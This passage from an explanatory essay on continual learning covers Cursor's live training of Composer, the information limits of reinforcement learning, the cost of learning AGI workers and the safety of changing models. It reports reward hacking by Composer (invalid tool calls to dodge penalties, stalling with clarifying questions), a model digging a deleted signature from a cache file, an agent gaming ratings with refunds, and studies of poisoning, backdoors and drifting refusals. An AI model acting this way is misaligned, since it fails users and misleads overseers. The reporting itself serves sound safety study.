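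The gains are small but plausible. Dzhulgakov calls live training "the cherry on top", and Cassano says it can't create a good model from scratch because people won't use a bad model, so it won't get any feedback. The model has to learn most of its skills in simulation before Cursor can release it to users.

### Reward hacking with real users

Reward hacking means getting a better score without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's live training.

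Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

The other case involved the part of the reward based on the model's edits. Composer couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some requests do need clarifying, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from continuing to ask questions, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

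Both problems arose because doing nothing earns a reward of zero. This works well in Tab, which should do nothing when the user would probably reject its suggestion. But Composer's users have asked for a piece of work, and if they can penalize only failed attempts, the best policy on every hard task is not to attempt it.

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. They also think it is more likely to be caught, because real users complain and each attempt then works like a bug report. Their argument is persuasive for faults that users notice within the hour or so that Composer's feedback usually takes. It doesn't cover habits that please users now but make their code unreliable six months later.

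Keeping users out of training wouldn't solve the problem either. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file during a simulated task that asked it to rebuild a deleted feature.

### How little one reward teaches

Cursor needs so much data for each update partly because a reward carries very little information. Toby Ord, in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. In pre-training, every token is the answer to a prediction, and late in training it still gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the result carries

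H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent, 0.47 when it is 90 per cent and only 0.08 when it is 99 per cent, so a model learns least from tasks it can already do.

| Training | Tokens for each answer or result | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, late stage | 1 | about 3 |
| Reasoning problems | more than 10,000 | less than 0.0001 |
| Long agent tasks | about 1 million | less than 0.000001 |

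Tab is an easy case by this measure. If a suggestion is 20 tokens long and users accept a quarter of them, each user response carries 0.8 bits, or 0.04 bits per token. That is 400 times Ord's figure for reasoning problems, which may help explain why Cursor succeeded with Tab first.

Ord's comparison probably overstates pre-training's advantage. He checks the 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he assumes has about a trillion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and finds that it could store about that much. But Patel calculates in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights could store only 0.075 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. With that figure, the advantage over reinforcement learning on reasoning problems falls from 30,000-fold to 750-fold, which is still very large.

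Ord warns that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, but the wording of a careless online comment hardly ever matters. He suspects that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on but does little to broaden their abilities. Cursor's experience is consistent with this, since Cursor trains for one kind of work.

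Live training also makes answers harder to judge, because a user makes each request only once and the trainer can't easily tell a poor answer from a hard task. In a simulator, a developer can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and see which ones went better than average. Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient", partly because the chips sit idle while they wait for data from the latest version of the model.

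Large numbers of users make up for these weaknesses. Suppose half of an agent's edits normally stay in the code. To reliably detect a relative improvement of 2.28 per cent in that share, a company needs results from about 30,000 edits by each of the two versions it is comparing. One programmer who receives 20 edits a day would need about eight years to supply both sets, while 100,000 such programmers would need less than an hour. Patel concludes that every online learner companies have successfully shipped has had to learn the same thing from millions of users. This approach works for preferences that most users share, but not for knowledge that only one employer needs.

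### Getting more from each session

Patel also thinks learning few bits from each attempt "may be a good thing". Reinforcement learning changes the model only as much as the outcome requires, so it is less likely to overwrite other abilities. That is a fair point about forgetting, but it doesn't help an operator who has only a hundred sessions to learn from.

On-policy self-distillation, which Patel also describes, is more promising for that operator. After a long session, the model has useful information in its context window. The trainer compares the model's predictions with and without that information, and changes the weights so that the model without it behaves more like the model with it. For text x and extra context c, it minimizes

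loss = Σₜ D(π(· | x₍<t₎), π(· | c, x₍<t₎))

where x₍<t₎ is the text before token t and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The model gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end. It can only learn what it is already able to work out from the context, though, so the method makes existing lessons last and doesn't discover new ones.

Cursor used a version of this to train Composer 2.5. When the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, that one error among hundreds of calls barely changed the final reward. Cursor therefore inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model to make the choice it would make with the reminder, even when the reminder was absent.

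Real work often provides enough feedback for this. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studies agents with frozen weights, describes a success-or-failure result alone as the weakest feedback a deployment produces. A resolved support ticket or an expert's review may also contain the right answer, which a trainer could use as the extra context.

### Is inference compute wasted?

Patel says that around 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's compute goes to inference. This compute serves customers, but he calls it a waste that laboratories do not also use it to improve the model.

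The forward pass that the chips have already run on every token is only a third of the arithmetic in a learning step, so a trainer that reused all of it would still have to do the other two-thirds.

In practice, training usually can't reuse the forward pass from serving. Cassano says that in Cursor's simulated training, the trainer has to repeat it because the model version that produced the text may be a few steps out of date. The backward pass also needs the model's internal activations, which serving software normally discards. At the earlier estimate of 21 megabytes per token, saving them for a billion tokens would take 21 petabytes, so it is easier to recompute them.

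Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as serving it, so a lab that uses 40 per cent of its compute for inference would need another 120 per cent of its current compute to learn from everything it serves. Chip time might increase by less, since training tends to use chips more efficiently than generating text does. But even if training were twice as efficient, the extra learning would need 60 per cent of current compute, as much as the lab now uses for everything except inference.

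Patel's claim that laboratories are throwing away valuable data is more plausible. A laboratory could train on only the most informative sessions. Training the example learner on a billion tokens in large batches costs about $270 in chip time at $2 an hour, so training on a careful selection would be affordable.

### Continual learning as a service

A company without Cursor's engineers might buy this kind of learning as a service. CLaaS, the research system that trains an adapter while it serves a model, is a prototype. A customer changes one line of code to send its agent's requests to the CLaaS server, which the agent uses like any other chat service. The test system needed only two H100s, one for serving and one for training.

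Because CLaaS keeps old interactions for replay, it often trains on answers from an earlier version of the model. It corrects for this by weighting each token's contribution by

ρ = π_now(y | x) / π_then(y | x)

which compares the probability of the answer y to prompt x under the current weights with its probability when the model gave it. A limit on the effect of ρ prevents very old answers from causing large updates.

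Fallah and colleagues compared how well several training algorithms keep a model following its instructions under attack. They gave the model 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen (%) | Final success on all groups (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not given | 27.2 | none |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
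| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO, which uses self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

The final scores include scenarios on which the model had already trained, so success on unseen groups is the better measure of learning. Self-distillation also led by a wide margin on unseen groups. Its lead over in-context learning is less impressive, because this small model did slightly worse when given earlier examples than with no learning. All the scenarios also exercised the same skill, and a program scored every answer.

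Even so, the result weakens the claim that live learning needs millions of users. One organisation could easily produce 100 scored sessions in a week. If self-distillation works as well on ordinary jobs, which nobody has shown yet, many organisations could train a useful adapter on their own data.

### Who owns the lessons

That would matter most to customers who don't want to share their data. A shared model trains on sessions that may contain a firm's source code, contracts or customer records. If the model memorises any of this, it might repeat it to a competitor, and deleting the original record doesn't remove its effect on the weights.

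Training on rewards alone probably reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. When a user approves an answer that quotes private code, the update makes the whole answer more likely, including the quotation. With self-distillation, the model learns more from each session, which could include more private information.

Pooling also exposes users to attacks from one another. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a laboratory would stop a malicious user from planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) in the model that everyone else uses.

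Patel still expects labs to press customers for their data. They might offer discounts to firms that allow training on their sessions, or withhold their best models from firms that don't. Firms may worry about helping to improve a product they will then find hard to leave, but they would also lose a lot by refusing.

The data can also end up with a different company. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" from developers' real work with agents, and designed the model for finance and legal work as well as programming. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). A customer who lets a small company use its sessions may therefore later be helping a much larger one.

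A large organisation could avoid much of this by pooling only its own employees' experience. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If 1,000 employees each had an assistant that processed 50 tokens a second, together the assistants would process a billion tokens in less than six hours, which is comparable to the amount Cursor uses in a cycle. A firm with ten employees would need about 14 working weeks to process as many.

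## What a population of continuously learning AGIs would cost

Companies can run today's models cheaply partly because they train a model once and then run as many copies as their chips allow. A possible objection to forecasts of abundant AGI is that this saving seems to disappear if every running copy also has to learn, which would make AGI scarce and expensive. According to BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs*, the world just after AGI's invention would be virtually unchanged if AGI needs so much computing power that only a few copies can run, but there could be hundreds of millions of copies or more if it needs little.

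The objection conflates the saving from training a model only once with the saving from batching many users' requests on the same chips. A copy that learns on the job still starts from the model its developer paid to train, so the first saving remains. The saving from batching is at risk only if each copy has private weights.

### Why training once gives increasing returns

Epoch AI has expressed the benefit of training once and running many copies as a formula. T is the compute spent on training a model, I is the compute spent on running it, and f(T, I) is the output. With training fixed, twice as much running compute produces twice the output, because the company can run twice as many copies:

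f(T, I) = g(T) · I

Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other. They can train a model for longer so that it needs less compute for each task, or save on training and let the model think for longer. Suppose they cut training compute by a factor of x and can make up for it by raising running compute by a factor of xᶜ:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · xᶜ)

Setting x equal to T gives f(1, I · Tᶜ), and since output is proportional to running compute,

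f(T, I) ∝ I · Tᶜ

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A laboratory that doubles its chips can double both T and I. Doubling I gives it twice as many copies, and doubling T makes each copy about twice as productive, so its output rises by a factor of 2¹⁺ᶜ, or about four.

This can't continue forever, because the trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and no amount of training will let a model produce an original token with less than about one FLOP. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns for a limited number of doublings.

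Learning on the job mainly changes I. If a learning copy takes k times as much running compute as a frozen one, the output becomes

f(T, I) ∝ (I/k) · Tᶜ

For the example learner, k is about 3 if arithmetic is the limit. If memory is the limit, a fully private learner needs 16 times as many chips as a frozen model with one user, and 16,000 times as many per person as a frozen model with 1,000 users. This loss is severe but constant. A laboratory that doubles its chips still gets about four times the output, because every copy benefits from the larger T.

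The exponent would matter less only if nobody could copy a trained learner and each needed its own education, as people do. Twice as many chips would then support twice as many workers of the same quality, and output would only double.

Epoch AI uses a toy economy to show why this difference is important. AI workers build chips, and the economy spends a share q of its chip stock K on training:

dK/dt = (1 − q) · K · Tᶜ

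dT/dt = q · K

Whenever K doubles, T doubles too, so growth keeps accelerating. Dividing the top line by k delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. If learners couldn't be copied, each worker's education would stay the same size and the chip stock would grow at a steady percentage rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model is very unrealistic. For example, its chips never wear out.

Pooled learning gives T another source of growth. Let n be the number of workers and t the training that one worker's experience provides. If running a worker takes a fixed amount of compute, output is proportional to

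n · (T + t)ᶜ with private learning

n · (T + nt)ᶜ with pooled learning

At 50 tokens a second, a worker takes in 360 million tokens in a 2,000-hour working year, which is tiny compared with a 15-trillion-token training set. A million workers take in 360 trillion. The formula overestimates the value of pooling, because a million workers see much the same things, and it underestimates the value of private learning, because 360 million tokens about one company may be what that company needs.

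### An estimate from the brain

The human brain is the one known general intelligence that learns on the job, and it has no separate inference phase. An estimate of the computing power needed to match it should therefore cover learning as well as thinking. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, adds up three parts:

total FLOP/s = standard signalling + learning + other signalling

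Carlsmith starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. On average, a signal crosses each one 0.1 to 1 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, and may even take less compute than signalling because many of the processes involved are slow. Scaling up from artificial networks that imitate the retina gives a higher range, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, but he treats this as weak evidence.

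He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. One H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. His estimate assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's figure in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Growing up takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, so a brain's education takes

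10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra put the cost of this much computation, the "lifetime anchor", at about $10 million in 2019, according to Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). It would now cost about $1.4 million on H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed and costing $2 an hour. Training the example model on 15 trillion tokens takes nearly three times as much computation.

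Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. It didn't fit what she knew about the training neural networks need, and it implied that laboratories could already have afforded to train such a system. She also multiplied the figure by a factor centred on 1,000, because she expected computers to be less efficient than brains. With that factor, the education would cost about $1.4 billion today.

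Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the multiplication. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so Byrnes thinks a further penalty counts the inefficiency twice. He says nobody has built such an AGI yet because nobody knows the algorithm.

### Could a brain-like learner run on one graphics card?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is more than enough for AGI. He thinks that 1 FLOP per signal is plausible, and that a program using the brain's methods would need far less computation than a simulation of the brain's neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them.

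An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AGI at human speed with John von Neumann's scientific ability, after researchers had spent a few years improving the algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one consumer graphics card could also train such a system from scratch.

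Memory is the weakest part of his case. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He reasoned that around a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to about a gigabyte. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 can't hold 100 gigabytes, but two H100s can.

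Byrnes also admitted that he had confused stored information with storage capacity. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, until the evidence favours one. This is a good reason to expect a continuous learner to need more memory than a frozen model with the same knowledge.

Two critics commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* base their estimates on synapse counts instead. One argues that a graphics card would spend most of its time fetching data, and that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 RTX 4090s. The other, an engineer who works on AI chips, allows one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, or 68 terabytes in total. Holding that much data would take about 960 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. The chips would cost $24 million, and the whole system perhaps $50 million. Byrnes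 replies that both critics are copying the brain's wiring, when a programmer could replace a cluster of neurons with a few lines of code. Neither side can settle this without knowing what the clusters do.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* applies the memory objection to training. It estimates that over 30 years a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations and moves about as many bytes in and out of memory. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Moving 10²⁴ bytes would take 83 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $166 million, which is more than 100 times the cost of the arithmetic, but a large laboratory could still afford it once.

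A more serious problem is that Byrnes's estimates depend on an algorithm no one has found. They assume that human intelligence rests on a learning method that is simple enough for people to understand and fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that someone will find it. His biggest doubt about the estimates is that researchers might miss an important principle and make up for it with far more computing power. In that case, the cost of today's language models would be a better guide than his estimates.

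Experience might also arrive too slowly. The lifetime anchor's 30 years are measured in the learner's own time, so a learner running ten times as fast as a person would need three calendar years. Byrnes points out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, the computation for a 30-year education would take 140 days, if the new algorithm could spread its work over as many chips. He expects most of the experience to come from books, videos and virtual worlds, which developers can speed up. A reply in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* similarly argues that people can do research after about 20 years of experience and that AI systems run about ten times as fast.

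That deals with the learner's education but not with what it learns on the job. It will still have to wait for customers to answer emails, and an accountant's AI will see only one year-end a year.

### Copying a trained learner

Only one learner has to go through the education, however long it takes. The developer can then copy its weights and put each copy in a different job, where it can keep learning separately. Training the example model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $4 million in chip time. Spread across 5,000 copies, that is a one-time cost of about $800 each.

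The value of copying depends on how much more computation education takes than a year's work. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio might be "several hundred million". The example learner's education takes about 42,000 times as much arithmetic as 2,000 hours of working and learning.

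If Byrnes is right about brain-like learners, the objection would be weak even if they couldn't be copied, because educating each one separately would only double the compute needed over a 20-year career. For learners built like language models, copying is essential, since each new worker would otherwise cost $4 million before starting work.

A company can also copy an experienced learner, which it can't do with a person, so even private learning need not start from nothing each time. After one copy has spent a year learning to run a warehouse, the company can put duplicates in its other warehouses, where they only have to learn what is different.

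### Merging what the copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often pointed out another advantage of digital copies. Identical copies of a network can study different material and then share what they learned by exchanging changes to their weights. People can't do this because their brains are wired differently, so they have to explain things to each other in words.

If n copies start with the same weights θ, and copy i computes the gradient gᵢ from its own experience, they can all apply the average:

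θ ← θ − (η/n) Σ gᵢ

They then remain identical, and each has learned a little from all n streams. This is the same calculation as ordinary batch training. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* notes that developers already combine updates from thousands of chips, and that the chips don't have to be exactly synchronized.

Byrnes asks whether a developer could merge what separate copies of a brain-like learner have learned. Suppose there are ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old, and for an hour one reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, and a third builds a virtual sandcastle. The merged model would have to be as good as if it had done all ten things in turn. Brains can't do this, but a commenter on the 2021 post replied that animals have never been able to split and merge, so they provide no evidence about whether their learning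 methods would allow it. Byrnes agrees that parallel experience would help but doesn't know how much, because some lessons have to come in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

Merging is much harder if the copies have worked apart for months. Suppose copy i has changed its weights by Δᵢ since they separated. The simplest merger is

θ_merged = θ_start + (1/n) Σ Δᵢ

Averaging 1,000 copies shrinks a change that only one of them made to a thousandth of its size, which may erase what that copy learned. Adding the changes at full size avoids this, but they can then interfere with each other, as Derehag's document adapters did. Frequent merging keeps the changes small and compatible, but it also keeps the copies nearly identical. The population then has one shared model, which is pooled learning, and it regains the saving from batching.

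Sharing experience also takes much less data than sharing weight changes. A record of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 kilobytes, while a full set of 16-bit gradients for the example learner takes 2 terabytes. Copies in different places would therefore do better to send their records to a central trainer, as Cursor's editor does.

### How many workers, at what cost

Comparing a learner with a human worker requires an estimate of how many tokens make up a day's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates this in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second is based on GPT-5, which typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million per eight-hour day. At 50 tokens a second, the example learner processes 1.44 million tokens in eight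 hours, so it is reasonable to count it as one worker if it can do the job.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s in 2025 and used 44 per cent of them to run models. The table below assumes that all of these chips run AI workers all year at $2 per chip-hour, and compares the workers with an employee who costs $200,000.

| Case | H100s per worker | Yearly cost | Compared with $200,000 | Workers on 1.1 million H100s |
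|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private weights, standard training | 208 | $3.6 million | 18 times | 5,300 |
| Fully private weights, leanest training | 26 | $456,000 | 2.3 times | 42,000 |
| Private adapter, 1% of the weights | 3.03 | $53,000 | 27% | 363,000 |
| Private adapter, 0.1% of the weights | 0.24 | $4,200 | 2% | 4.6 million |
| Pooled learning from every token | 0.037 | $650 | 0.3% | 30 million |
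| Frozen model, no learning | 0.013 | $228 | 0.1% | 85 million |

In the last four rows, 1,000 workers share the 13 chips that hold the common model. The adapter and pooled rows also include the arithmetic for learning, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed. The Adafactor recipe is the leanest training method, but nobody has tested it at this scale.

Learning alone reduces the population from 85 million to 30 million, and private weights reduce it to thousands. Continuous learning therefore makes AGI scarce and expensive when a large model's weights are all private, but not when learning is pooled. Even a 1 per cent adapter costs about a quarter of the salary.

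The largest population estimates are too high because the table leaves out KV caches. A cache of 10 gigabytes per worker would take up an eighth of an H100's memory and add about $2,200 a year to the cost of each worker. That would more than quadruple the cost of a pooled worker and reduce the number of pooled workers to about 7 million. In addition, H100 equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but most of these workers are limited by memory.

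Epoch AI's median estimate is also 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate is for frozen GPT-5 workers running only on OpenAI's inference chips, and it assumes a model that needs up to nine times as much arithmetic per token as the example model. Dividing the same computing power by Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per worker gives about 116,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its median estimate, but its rounded figures give a factor of about 70.

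The brain-based estimates vary even more if memory sets the limit. A learner that fits Byrnes's revised figure of 100 gigabytes would need two H100s, so OpenAI's stock would support 550,000 such learners, each costing $35,000 a year. At 68 terabytes, each learner would need 850 H100s, and the stock would support about 1,300. How much memory an AGI needs therefore affects the result more than whether it learns continuously.

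### Working hours and chip prices

A learner that runs all year works 8,760 hours, more than four times as many as a full-time employee. A fairer comparison is between the employee's salary and the cost of running the learner for 2,000 hours, assuming the chips do other work the rest of the time. A salary of $200,000 is $100 an hour. Dividing this by the number of chips the learner uses gives the highest hourly price per chip at which the learner costs no more than the employee.

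| Case | 2,000 hours at $2.00 | 2,000 hours at $2.74 | All year at $2.74 | Break-even price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private, standard training | $832,000 | $1.1 million | $5.0 million | $0.48 |
| Fully private, leanest training | $104,000 | $142,000 | $624,000 | $3.85 |
| Private adapter, 1% | $12,000 | $17,000 | $73,000 | $33 |
| Pooled learning | $150 | $200 | $890 | $2,700 |

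At October's rental index price of $2.74, a fully private learner would already cost less than the employee if the leanest training method worked and someone used the chips all day. With standard training, it would cost more than five times as much.

Falling costs could close that gap quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, scoring about 27 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath cost about a third as much in December 2025 as it had eight months earlier. At the estimated rate, the learner that now costs $3.6 million a year would cost $200,000 a year after 15 to 22 months.

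Private learners probably won't get cheaper that fast. Part of the decline comes from models that reach an answer in fewer tokens, which doesn't reduce the memory a learner occupies. Better KV cache handling doesn't shrink its optimizer state either. Smaller models with the same ability would help, but Epoch AI warns that such models can be brittle and that benchmarks may exaggerate their quality. Models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, either. If the cost of a private learner halved each year, it would take just over four years to reach $200,000, or two for a learner that needs its chips for only 2,000 hours. However, the hourly price of an H100 has been rising.

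AGI itself could push chip rental prices much higher. In the comments on *Counting AGIs*, Byrnes argues that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid every other customer for chips, because it could turn computing power directly into revenue. Others replied that existing contracts would slow this down and that governments might restrict it. But if Byrnes is right, today's rental prices are a poor guide to what AI workers would cost after the first few months.

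Higher chip prices would add most to the cost of private learners. If chips cost $10 an hour, even the leanest fully private learner would cost more than the employee, while an adapter would still cost less than a third as much. The 208 chips that one private learner needs with standard training could support about 5,600 pooled workers, or 1,300 with 10-gigabyte caches. An owner would use those chips for a private learner only if its knowledge of one job were worth more than the pooled workers' work.

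Workers with frozen weights can also compete with continuously learning ones, if they can learn through text. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) compared several ways for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to learn three kinds of task in succession. The paper's method keeps a collection of prompts, refines them as tasks arrive, and adds a new one when a change would damage earlier skills. It finished 7.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, and it forgot less. Three tasks are far from a year's work, and the model learned in stages instead of from a live stream. But a worker that learns this way can share its weights with all the others, so it costs about as much as a frozen model that doesn't learn, plus the extra text it has to read and the compute for revising its prompts.

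## Testing and supervising a model that keeps changing

Besides being cheaper, a worker that learns by revising its prompts still has the weights its developer tested. Almost everything a developer publishes about a model's safety refers to a single version. Evaluations measure how that version behaves on fixed sets of tasks, and in red-teaming, people try to make it misbehave. A system card reports the results, and a safety case is an argument, based on those results, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Once the weights change, these documents no longer describe the model in use.

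Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, consider repeated testing and approval a bigger cost of continual learning than chip time. Between release and retirement, a model undergoes benchmarks, a red-team review, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, and the results apply only to the exact file tested. Teaching the model a changed policy produces a different file, so someone has to repeat this work.

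The evidence so far suggests that learning a new policy often changes other things in the model too. If it didn't, a developer could skip most of that work.

### How new training undoes old training

A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to. This behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so it can fade like any other ability. Qi and others showed in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

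In both cases, people had chosen the training data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that people have much less control over an agent that learns from its own experience, because nobody selects what it learns from or mixes in safety examples.

Some of those lessons may come from an attacker. In the best-known case, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abusive messages on Twitter in 2016, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Users can also talk a frozen chatbot into abuse, but the effect ends with the conversation, whereas a model that learns from all its users could carry it over to everyone else. Giving each customer private weights would confine the damage to that customer, but attackers could still reach the model through the emails and web pages it learns from. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists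 such poisoning and the accidental loss of safety training as the two ways a previously safe model could become unsafe through continual learning.

### Drift without an attacker

Shao and colleagues tested whether agents that improve themselves can become harmful by accident, which they call misevolution. The agents changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (how they arrange their calls to the model).

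Researchers tested models that update their weights by writing their own coding problems and training on solving them. Every model became less safe on standard tests, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers then repeated the training for 200 steps, testing two of the models every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. A separate agent that operates a computer avoided phishing websites before its self-training but lost that caution completely afterwards.

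Agents with frozen weights also drifted. The table shows how they responded to requests for harmful programs.

| What the agent changed | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | Attacks succeeding before (%) | Attacks succeeding after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

The memory belonged to a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, that had spent three rounds summarising strategies from ordinary software tasks. It was compared with an agent that had no memory, so part of the fall may come from having pages of coding advice in the context window, regardless of what the advice is. The workflow result has a clearer cause. The optimized workflow generates three solutions and combines them, and it tended to favour the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

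Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent's answers stayed about equally safe for 50 to 60 rounds and then became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had just received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings. The test used only ten questions every ten rounds, but Shao and colleagues saw similar shortcuts in 40 other cases covering sales, service, medicine and finance. They also gave leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, short histories of past actions and feedback. Several models then took actions that harmed the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the histories, none did. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure measures how easily models pick up a bad shortcut, and real work might teach them one far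 less often.

A longer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent built on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights worked through more than 800 harmless web tasks and reused its experience. The success rate of attacks rose from about 52 per cent to just over 55 and never returned to its starting level. To detect a three-point rise reliably, a single before-and-after comparison would need about 4,300 independent attacks on each version. About half the attacks already succeeded before the agent had learned anything, which seems the more urgent problem.

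*SEABench* (2026) has a better design for separating the effects of learning from faults that were already there. It pairs every evolving agent with a copy that doesn't evolve and compares the two on later tasks, which may be unrelated to what the agent learned. For instance, an agent might change a stored skill while solving a mathematics problem and then be tested on a calendar invitation. In one example, the evolved agent disclosed access information that the task didn't require, while the copy kept it private. These agents also had frozen weights, so a worker that learns through prompts needs retesting too, although a person can at least read its prompts.

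### Can memory change what a model values?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want from it), predicted this sort of drift before most of these experiments. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), he argues that companies will want agents that remember, because people who can't form new memories are hard to employ for knowledge work. By memory he means any learning that lasts beyond one session, whether in weights or in notes.

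Most of what an agent remembers will be harmless, such as the folder where it should file a report. But an agent's beliefs affect how it applies its values. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without acquiring a new value. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and its behaviour could change suddenly. In the milder case of the refund agent, the goal of pleasing customers stayed the same and only the agent's belief about how to do so changed.

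Preventing this is difficult because the dangerous beliefs come from the same process as the useful ones. Herd also thinks an agent that reflects on its values might make them more consistent, which he calls value crystallization, and he can't predict whether the result would be better or worse for people. His evidence at the time was thin, mainly reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and of groups of models that made radical statements after long conversations with each other. He acknowledged that he hadn't looked into these reports closely. He suggested testing the idea with existing memory systems in simple text-based worlds, and the customer service simulation comes close to that.

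One reader replied that this is a main reason most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd thought that was too pessimistic. He wrote that a learning agent would still have a language model at its core, so methods for aligning and testing today's models would remain useful. He has since become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, but he is still not very optimistic.

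### Learning as a way to correct faults

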